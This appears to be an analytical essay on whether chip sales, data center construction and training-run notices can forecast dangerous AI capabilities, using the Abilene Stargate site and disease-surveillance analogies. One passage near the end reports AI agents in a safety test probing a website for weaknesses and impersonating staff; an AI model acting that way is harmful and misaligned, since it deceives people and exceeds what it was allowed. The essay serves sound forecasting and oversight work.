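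Chip factories have the longest lead. New machines for an existing factory take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and Epoch AI estimates a total of about two years including installation and the time needed to reach a good yield. A new advanced factory takes four to five years. Epoch AI gives no separate figure for packaging, the step that joins processors to memory. Memory shortages can raise prices, and Soto and colleagues suggest watching South Korean export prices because two Korean firms make about 70% of the world's standard computer memory. Factory output serves many buyers, so it is a poor guide to which developer will get ahead.

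Chip suppliers' revenue gives little advance notice of growth in the computing power available for AI. Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, reports sales about a month after each quarter ends, which is about two and a half months after the average chip in the report was sold. Epoch AI assumes one quarter between a chip's sale and its use, so the report comes out only about two weeks before the average chip is put to use. Orders would give more notice, but companies rarely publish them in detail.

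Large technology companies report capital spending every quarter, but the figure combines land, buildings, chips and networking equipment that will come into use at different times. It also includes spending unrelated to AI and leaves out some capacity that companies lease instead of building.

Poleg's *Three Layers of the AI Buildout* compares Nvidia's revenue, the capital spending of five large buyers and American data center construction since late 2022. Nvidia's revenue rose first and fastest. At a single site, construction comes first, because the building has to exist before the chips arrive. Nvidia's revenue probably led overall because buyers first put new chips into data centers they already had, and only later ran out of room. The three series differ in scope and their quarters cover different dates, so they can't show how long the lead was.

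The table lists the inputs roughly in the order they move at a new site. Chip factories are the exception because their construction may start before anyone has chosen the site.

| Input | What outsiders can observe | Who publishes it | Reporting delay | Time until usable compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Requests for large supplies, new substations and power plants | Grid operators, permit offices | Irregular | 2–3 years for a very large power plant |
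| Land and permits | Cleared ground, building and air-quality applications | Local authorities, satellite operators | Days for images, variable for permits | 1–2 years, or about 2 at gigawatt scale |
| Construction | Roofs, cooling units, monthly spending | Epoch AI, US Census Bureau | Days to months for images, about a month for spending | About 5 months after the roof is finished |
| Chip-making capacity | New factories and machines, output, memory prices | Manufacturers, statistical agencies | Weeks to months | About 2 years for an upgrade, 4–5 for a new factory |
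| Chip orders and supplier revenue | Announced orders, quarterly sales | Chip companies | About a month after the quarter for sales | About 6 months from purchase, 3 from sale |
| Capital spending | Quarterly totals | Large technology companies | About a month after the quarter | From months to years, depending on what they bought |
| Training run | Remarks by executives, sometimes only after release | Developers | Up to the developer | None, since the chips are already at work |
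| Legal notice | A developer's estimate of its training compute | Developers, to the European Commission | Up to two weeks, and not public | None, for the same reason |

### How Epoch AI reads a building site

Epoch AI tracks individual data centers with satellite images, permits and company statements. Its researchers start with a report that a data center exists. For example, after a newspaper mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they searched images of one county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they looked like Amazon's data centers in Indiana.

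A warehouse can look much like a data center from above, but an AI data center has cooling units with large fans around or on top of the building, rows of backup generators and a substation. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show land clearing and new buildings, and Epoch AI says they are available about every three days when the sky is clear. Counting the fans requires purchased images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

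The researchers use the cooling equipment to estimate the power of the computers inside:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The water flow in a permit implies about 212 megawatts. Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the other equipment, gives the number of chips. One building at a site in Abilene, Texas, has 103 megawatts and about 50,000 chips, or about 2 kilowatts per chip.

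Permits can reveal plans for AI sites before construction is visible. An air-quality application usually lists the diesel backup generators and their total capacity, and that capacity often matches the site's peak power demand. The application may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. However, plans change, and the largest AI sites increasingly have backup capacity well below their peak demand.

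Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a data center building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if cooling and power equipment are still missing. It estimates that a site takes about 2.1 years to reach one gigawatt of total facility power, including cooling. For individual sites, GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation.

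About 80% of the power estimates in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. According to the same source, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so an error of that size equals about five months of growth. Some errors are larger. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

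The database covered 96 sites in late 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that it includes 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%). It is more complete for large American sites than for small or foreign ones, and it often can't show which AI company is using a building. Others do similar work privately. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its data center model to companies instead of publishing it. Paying customers may therefore get an earlier warning than the public or governments that rely on public data.

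### From cleared land to GPT-5.5

The Abilene site, the first of OpenAI's Stargate data centers, shows the lead time from start to finish. Robb (2025), in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, reports that the developer Lancium found the land and supplied the power, and that Crusoe was to build the facility. Oracle owns the chips. So an observer who followed only OpenAI would have missed most of the early evidence.

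Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the clearing of land to 31 May 2024. A 200-megawatt substation had been there since 2022. Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia chips in June 2025, and Building 1 was fully operating by about 26 September. Epoch AI chose that date because Crusoe announced four days later that the first phase was live, and because a satellite image showed cars parked neatly beside Building 1 while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2.

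OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). Six days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had trained the model at Abilene.

| Date | Event | Months before the release of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Land clearing begins | 23 |
| January 2025 | OpenAI announces the Stargate programme | 15 |
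| June 2025 | First racks of chips arrive | 10 |
| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 is operating | 7 |
| 12 March 2026 | OpenAI's chief executive says a model is in training at Abilene | 1.4 |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 0 |

The lead depends on the starting point, as it does with sewage and case dates. Cleanview counts from September 2024, when the walls started going up, and gets 12 months to operation, compared with 16 from land clearing. The end point matters too. Only two of the eight buildings at Abilene were operating when GPT-5.5 came out, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around 1 November 2026. Its figures for total power show the site passing one gigawatt only then, 29 months after the first earthworks and somewhat later than the 2.1-year average would suggest. OpenAI doesn't say whether every stage of GPT-5.5's training took place at Abilene.

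Hardly anyone could have used the full 23 months. Satellite images showed the cleared land within days, but not that the site was for OpenAI. The January 2025 announcement gave a clearer but shorter lead. GlobeSt reported the launch of Epoch AI's public map only in January 2026, so much of the timeline was reconstructed afterward, like the New Haven readings from frozen sludge. Financial news could also come late. Robb reported in December 2025 that Lancium had just secured $600 million for its first 1.2 gigawatts, more than two months after Building 1 began operating.

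Even Epoch AI, a close observer, had to revise its dates. Its *Changelog* records that the researchers had expected Buildings 3 and 4 to be operating by 1 April 2026. After Oracle posted on 22 April that only 200 megawatts were in operation, they moved that date to late May. They also moved Buildings 7 and 8 from July to November.

In September 2026, Oracle said on an investor call that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to OpenAI. Epoch AI took this to mean that the chips were installed and ready to use. State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* used the same call but classed the chips as "installing", because delivery is not the same as operation.

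Early reports also understated the size of the site. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene* reported a plan to install 64,000 GB200 units by the end of 2026. Each unit contains two chips, for a total of 128,000 chips. At about 50,000 chips a building, the eight finished buildings would hold roughly 400,000, about three times as many.

Construction at a second Stargate site, in Shackelford County 20 kilometres from the Abilene site, is an early signal whose outcome is not yet known. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* dates land clearing to August 2025 and the first steel frames to January 2026, and projects 1,400 megawatts of IT power, about 1.7 times Abilene's. At Abilene's pace, the first building would open around the end of 2026. If the site took the average time to reach a gigawatt, it would do so around September 2027.

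### Training runs and legal notices

Once the chips are running, the next event is a training run, which developers rarely announce in advance. The web page *GPT-6* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying on 12 March 2026 that the company was training "right now" at Abilene. The page suggests that he meant GPT-6, but GPT-5.5 seems more likely, since it came out six weeks later. Outsiders could therefore tell from the remark that a strong model was coming, but not which one.

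The size of a training run may become public only when the model does. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reported that figure for GPT-6 Astra in the week OpenAI began to release it, so the figure gave no earlier warning than a confirmed case does in an epidemic. The article also mentions plans to bring 400,000 chips online for whatever comes next, which is an early signal for a later model.

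The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission privately, without delay and at most two weeks after the model meets that condition or "it becomes known that it will be met".

The second trigger makes the notice an early signal. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that companies allocate computing power before a large training run, so they should estimate the total before the run starts. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the two-week notice period begins. The notice should therefore reach the Commission around the start of the main run, with the estimated compute to two significant figures and the developer's method for estimating it. A developer whose estimate is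 below the threshold must keep tracking compute, because later training counts towards the total.

These notices are confidential. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models concerned and keep it up to date, but it sets no deadline for adding a model, and the Commission must respect trade secrets. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also applies the duty to notify to models placed on the EU market, so a model that a company keeps for its own researchers could be exempt. Compliance may have improved since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand information and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover.

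Training runs above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold are no longer unusual. Building 1 at Abilene can perform about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second at its peak. If training used 30% of that, the rate Epoch AI assumes in an example, the building would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a day and a half. The estimate in a developer's notice is now more informative than the fact that the developer sent a notice.

### The leads in doublings

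To express these leads in doublings, we need a doubling time for capabilities. The usual measure of capabilities is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes 50% of the time. Soto and colleagues say only that it doubles "every several months". The more exact figure of four months comes from others who used METR's data. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, using the stricter version of the measure in which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Anthropic, an AI developer, put the doubling time at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026.

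METR's own estimates of the doubling time have varied more. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. In March, METR corrected a modelling problem that had raised recent values by up to 20%. In May, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which the best models had already reached. The tasks mostly involve software and machine learning, so the results may not apply to other skills.

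So nobody can properly check the four-month figure on the newest models. More recently, in November 2026, Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks was rising by 14 points a year, a pace it had held since September 2024. That is evidence against a sudden slowdown, but the index rises in a straight line, so it has no doubling time to compare with the four-month figure.

With a four-month doubling time, the leads in doublings are:

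| Lead | Length | Lead in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | 6 months | 1.5 |
| Building Colossus | 122 days | 1 |
| Building a data center | 1–2 years | 3–6 |
| Building a gigawatt site | 2.1 years | 6.3 |
| Land clearing at Abilene to GPT-5.5 | 23 months | 5.7 |
| Operation of Building 1 to GPT-5.5 | 7 months | 1.7 |

Suppose the length of tasks the best model can handle doubles every four months. If the best model could handle one-hour tasks when a gigawatt site broke ground, the best model two years later would handle 64-hour tasks. Over the six months needed to buy chips, task length would grow 2.8-fold. At METR's 89-day doubling time, it would double 2.1 times in six months and 8.2 times in two years. At a doubling time of seven months, close to the long-run average, it would double only 0.9 times in six months and 3.4 times in two years.

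If infections doubled every three days, New Haven's sewage signal led cases by 2 to 2.7 doublings when cases were dated by report, and by at most 0.7 when they were dated by specimen. Measured in doublings, chip purchases thus give about as much notice as a good sewage programme did when test results were slow, and a new data center gives two or three times as much. The AI figures cover only the time until the chips can run. Training and testing add to it, and took another seven months at Abilene.

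As with sewage, reporting delays use up some of the lead. Quarterly accounts hide three months of change, which is only 0.75 doublings at a four-month doubling time, while a week between sewage samples hides 2.3 doublings of an epidemic that doubles every three days. Revisions use up more of the lead than quarterly reporting does. Epoch AI's researchers moved the opening of Abilene's last two buildings from July to November, a shift of one full doubling.

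Waiting until a training run starts leaves much less warning. If a run and its testing took six months, a notice sent two weeks after the start would give the Commission about 1.4 doublings of warning. Altman's public remark came six weeks before the release of GPT-5.5, or a third of a doubling. A sewage signal one day ahead of cases would also give a third of a doubling if the epidemic doubled every three days.

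## How well could those inputs forecast dangerous AI capabilities?

A long lead time is useful only if a surge in chips or data centers usually leads to more capable AI, and if sudden gains in capability rarely happen without such a surge. Epidemiologists judge a signal by whether a known mechanism ties it to infections, whether the ratio between the two stays stable, how many of its alarms are false, and whether it changed direction before past epidemics did. We can judge AI inputs by the same criteria.

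A dangerous capability is harder to define than an infection. A capability is dangerous if it lets a person or an AI system cause serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks, but the measures with the longest history track general ability, mostly in programming and mathematics. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a forum post, says that capability also has no natural unit. Officials can count infections, but the distance between two scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index depends on the statistical model behind it. High scores also don't guarantee useful work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test on the institute's own tasks in which none of the six models, including the two that lead the index, met its standard for employees.

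### Why more compute should mean more capability

Developers use compute to train models and to run experiments that show them how to train better ones. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model on these two uses. Let Y be METR's time horizon, C training compute, E experimental compute and A algorithmic efficiency, which multiplies what each unit of training compute achieves. Then

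Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

where β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find and λ how much extra experiments help. If g stands for a growth rate, the time horizon grows at

g(Y) = γ·[g(C) + (λ/β)·g(E)]

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, so does the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this directly on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used the same methods but different amounts of compute. A single value of γ explained 91% of the variation in time horizon that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. A similar test in disease surveillance would be to measure viral shedding in patients instead of inferring it from wastewater.

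The evidence is also limited because the researchers had only two model families, estimated many of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and saw the gains flatten for the largest models. They don't consider the result decisive. A rougher comparison across many models, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, is harder to interpret because newer models have better algorithms as well as more compute. Still, the mechanism is plausible and has some support.

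### One unit of compute buys more each year

The ratio of capability to compute is much less stable. Algorithmic progress raises it every year, as better methods reach the same capability with less training compute. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5. An observer who tracked only the size of OpenAI's training runs would have expected GPT-5 to be the weaker model.

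Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, finds rates higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates, the highest of them from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. It also cites *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues), which found slower progress for small models than for the largest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* instead measures the least compute any model used to match a level that others had already reached.

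| Estimate | What it covers | Gain in efficiency per year | Compute needed for the same result two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | First stage of training, small models | 1.5-fold | 44% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | First stage of training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 16% |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | First stage of training | 3-fold | 11% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All of training | 3.5-fold | 8% |
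| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Algorithmic efficiency in general | 2- to 6-fold | 3–25% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All of training | 10-fold | 1% |
| MIRI | Matching an earlier model | 16- to 60-fold | 0.03–0.4% |

The MIRI estimate combines separate rates for different capability levels, so it depends on how much weight each level gets. One version, whose author chose the weights by judgement, is close to 60-fold.

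Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, but the relationship between compute and capabilities drifts as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, the drift is about 70% as fast as the growth in compute. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, the drift is faster than the growth in compute. Drift on this scale would make sewage data useless. In California's Central Valley, the ratio of cases to sewage signal drifted only about a tenth as fast as an epidemic grows when it doubles every week.

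A forecaster can allow for drift if its speed is known and steady, but a wrong estimate of that speed can cause large errors. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews compute-based forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. They came close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the post puts the actual figure at 200%. After five years, that error alone makes effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) 65 times larger than forecast.

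Algorithmic progress may depend on compute, which would make compute a better signal than the table suggests. Earlier work estimated that algorithms made the first stage of training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models, and traced much of the gap to methods that help more as models get bigger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that much of the apparent progress would have been missing if compute had stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues raise another possible explanation, that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. In that case, they might find other methods if chips became scarce.

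Newer training methods also change how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which had additional training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. The extra training probably used less than 10% of the compute in GPT-4o's first stage of training, although outsiders can't be sure that o1 was built on GPT-4o. Tools such as web search and coding environments add capability after training, without using any more training compute.

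### Chips that never train a leading model

Growth in the world's AI chips can raise a false alarm because organizations other than the leading developers probably use most of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 10% to 15%. The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain, since both also use chips to recommend content and Google rents many to cloud customers.

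The leading developers' share of the world's compute is changing too. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's tripled, so total chip sales understated the leading developers' growth. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies with 20% of the world's compute would hold about 80% within five years if their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's tripled. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry, and chip sales would track their compute better.

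Companies can also rent their chips to other developers. xAI built the Colossus 1 data center, but in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it. An observer who detected the new compute there would have been wrong about who would use it.

Some planned data centers never open. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by *The Economist* that at least 20 American projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. The cancelled investment is small compared with total AI investment, which is approaching $1 trillion a year, but the count leaves out sites that open late. An alarm based on permits will therefore come earlier than one based on chip deliveries, but it will be less reliable. Waiting for a second sewage sample involves the same trade-off.

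A collapse in investment would be a bigger problem than scattered cancellations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by human researchers, treats capital spending as a set of informed bets by people who stand to lose money. But AI laboratories pay for much of their compute with investors' money instead of revenue, so spending partly measures optimism. A fall in spending wouldn't mean the danger had passed, since even flat spending keeps adding chips.

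Hidden data centers would cause missed alarms. Outsiders can measure some sites that their owners say little about. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. But Epoch's public map covers only about half of the world's AI compute, and a developer who rents chips in many ordinary data centers has no construction site for outsiders to find.

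### What happened at the last turning point

No published study appears to have tested whether growth in AI inputs, as outsiders could see them at the time, changed before growth in capabilities did. The closest is Whitfill and colleagues' comparison of OpenAI's research compute with its models' time horizons from 2018 to 2025. On a logarithmic scale, both are nearly straight lines with almost the same slope. The lines would match equally well if one were shifted earlier or later, as would two epidemic curves growing at a steady rate, so the comparison can't show whether compute leads capabilities.

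The clearest acceleration in AI capabilities came in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April of that year and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, which allows only five attempts at each programming task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

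Only some inputs would have given warning of this. Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, so an alarm based on chip sales would have gone off months before the first bend. OpenAI's research compute had grown at a fairly steady rate since 2018, so an alarm based on it would not have gone off, even though OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. If reasoning training needed little extra compute at first, the chip-sales alarm may have been right by luck. More chips probably did help in one way, because reasoning models use more compute to answer each question.

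The bend also casts doubt on the constant ratio in Whitfill and colleagues' model. According to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Reasoning training initially used a tiny share of compute, so developers could expand it far faster than their total supply of chips, but only until it took up much of that supply. METR's tasks no longer measure the best models reliably enough to check that prediction.

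A proper test would look something like this:

| Part | Proposal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, data center power coming into use, and leading developers' research compute | Researchers reconstructed much of the history later, and developers' figures are mostly annual |
| Outcomes | Epoch AI's index, METR's time horizon and a measure of one dangerous skill, such as cyberattacks | Epoch AI changed its index's method in November 2026, and the dangerous-skill series may be too short |
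| Dates | First quarter of 2022 to third quarter of 2026 | 19 quarters with one clear turning point |
| Method | Forecast capability growth two to eight quarters ahead, with and without inputs, using only data published by then | Shared upward trends match at any shift, so the test has to use changes in growth rates, which are noisy |
| Alarm | A rise in input growth of a size fixed in advance | With one real event, sensitivity can only be 0% or 100% |

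McDonald and colleagues could test their COVID-19 signals in 306 regions, each with its own waves, but AI has had only one history to test against. Comparing individual developers would add cases, but they wouldn't be independent, because developers buy from the same chip supplier and copy one another's methods.

A slowdown in compute growth would provide a second turning point. Using OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues project that AI will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. If time horizons keep growing at the old pace after compute growth slows, compute is a poorer predictor than their model implies.

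### If AI speeds up AI research

The most dangerous missed warning would come from AI systems improving AI research. Better models could help produce still better models on the same chips, so capability could accelerate while construction and chip sales stayed on trend. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assuming that compute, not research labor, limits the discovery of better algorithms. Their argument for compute as a predictor therefore fails if AI speeds up research in this way.

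Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill, study when progress would speed up without any growth in chips or staff. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it happens if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more point of capability
- the points of capability gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit of natural logarithm)

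Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the first number is about 1. The third is about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index. The acceleration would therefore sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by at least about 15% (1/6.5).

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that engineers' speed-up from AI grows 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speed-up from a newer model, which is 9% a point when compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

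The conclusion depends heavily on the first number. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in the highest Epoch AI estimate, while research effort still triples, the first number is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, the threshold rises. That is also possible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. The published data aren't enough to tell whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

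Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the same feedback with a reproduction number, like the one for epidemics:

R = χ·a/σ

Here a is how much a gain in capability would raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. If R were 1.2 and a cycle took four months, an initial gain would take at least 15 months to double, even with unlimited research effort. Gains could therefore compound for a while before anyone saw it in the benchmarks.

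The formula doesn't include the amount of compute, so more chips can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. In Burtsev's model, improvements that pass between companies can also push the whole industry above 1 even if every company is below 1. He has no measured values for these quantities, so the model identifies which ones to measure but doesn't estimate how close the threshold is.

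*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) illustrates how much a chip count could miss. Its model of agreements to restrain AI assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. It also assumes that, with the same compute, research becomes ten times as fast between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses the best human experts. Getting that tenfold speed-up from chips alone would take 100 times as many.

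Some evidence suggests that AI already helps with research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 were more cautious about the effect of such help. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave 8%.

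The main argument against a runaway acceleration is that other inputs will run short. Testing new ideas requires chips, and developers may also lack good training data or money. AI may also improve only some parts of the work. Suppose two steps of training cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost halves, and then progress stalls until somebody improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts, and think acceleration is likelier in skills that computers can check automatically, such as programming and mathematics. Finding software flaws is partly such a skill, so AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks could still accelerate.

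### Screening models or forecasting them

People disagree about training compute as a signal partly because they disagree about what it is for. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using it because developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders such as cloud companies can verify it without learning trade secrets, and it is roughly proportional to cost, so rules based on it spare small developers. But the paper acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous.

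The later article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff argues that training compute is becoming a worse proxy for capabilities. One reason is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the student would need 3 × 10²⁴. A rule that counted only the student's training would place it below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Google has to comply with such rules, which is a reason for some caution about its staff's criticism. But the article doesn't call for abolishing thresholds. It says the most advanced capabilities will probably still come from the largest compute budgets, and that thresholds can identify models that deserve a closer look.

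Compute is better suited to this screening role than to forecasting. A screen still works when the ratio of capability to compute drifts, as long as regulators keep adjusting the threshold so that it catches most dangerous models. Forecasting when a capability will appear requires knowing the ratio itself. Screening misses models that become dangerous after training because they gain better tools, so it must be combined with direct tests.

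### Signals closer to the outcome

Sarma and colleagues consider how much AI speeds up AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. They suggest that planners should reconsider long timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Such measures are more like emergency-visit data than wastewater data because they come later than chip purchases, but they can reveal an acceleration that data on inputs would not show.

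| Signal | Who would have to publish it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute's share of research spending | Developers | Also rises if chips get more expensive |
| Research compute spent on running AI systems | Developers | Shows how much they use AI, not how much it helps |
| Researchers' own estimates of their speed-up | Developers, or outside survey teams | People overestimate the help they get |
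| Difficult code added to public projects | Anyone who analyses the code | Covers only a few projects |
| Incidents in which AI systems cause or attempt harm | Developers, testers and victims | Depends on somebody noticing and reporting |

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes the first measure and describes it as easy to collect, because companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes. The share should rise as AI systems take over work from people. However, Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending spent on running AI systems.

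Surveys give inconsistent figures. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported four times. Counts of code don't rely on self-report, but they can rise as AI writes more lines without adding much of value. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* tries to correct for this by looking at effort. In the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, contributors added very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This can be measured without OpenAI's cooperation, but a single project may not represent the company's unpublished research.

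Developers have reasons to keep the better measures private, since figures on automation could help competitors or attract regulators, and a company that published alone would be the only one taking those risks. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest a joint voluntary commitment or an information-sharing agreement that governments help to arrange. They think attempts to infer automation from outside would be far less reliable.

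Incident reports are the closest counterpart to symptoms. In October 2026, during a safety test by another organisation, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff. They reached no private data, and Epoch AI published its account on 13 November. Reports like this come too late to forecast a capability, because an AI system has already used it, but they can give warning of more serious harm.

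The number of reports will also grow as companies run more agents and get better at noticing what they do, just as case counts grow with testing. To tell whether agents are becoming more dangerous or just more numerous, analysts would have to divide incidents by the hours that agents ran, much as laboratories divide virus readings by a marker of human waste. For most incidents, only the developers know those hours.
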